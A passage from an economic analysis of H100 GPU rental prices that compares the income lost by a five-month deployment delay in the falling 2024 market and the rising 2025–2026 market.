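The falling-market case assumes that the one-year rent dropped smoothly from $3.00 to $2.20 during 2024 and then stayed there. The rising-market case uses SemiAnalysis's prices for October 2025 and March 2026, followed by the October 2026 price of $2.74. Both cases assume that customers pay for every hour.

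| | Planned start in January 2024 | Planned start in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent at the planned start | $3.00 | $1.70 |
| Rent five months later | $2.64 | $2.35 |
| Change in rent while waiting | −12% | +38% |
| Income over 17 months, on-time chip | $34,300 | $24,900 |
| Income over 17 months, late chip | $23,100 | $20,600 |
| Income lost by waiting | $11,200 | $4,300 |

In 2024 the delay cost about 40% of the H100's $28,000 price. In the rising market it cost about 17% of the 2025 price of $26,000. The chip could be rented for much more by the time it started working, but this made up for only part of the five months without income.

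Waiting could have earned more only for an owner who would otherwise have locked in a low rent. Total rent from a chip rented out at $1.70 for three years from October 2025 would fall behind that from a chip rented out at $2.35 from March 2026 about 18 months into the first contract.
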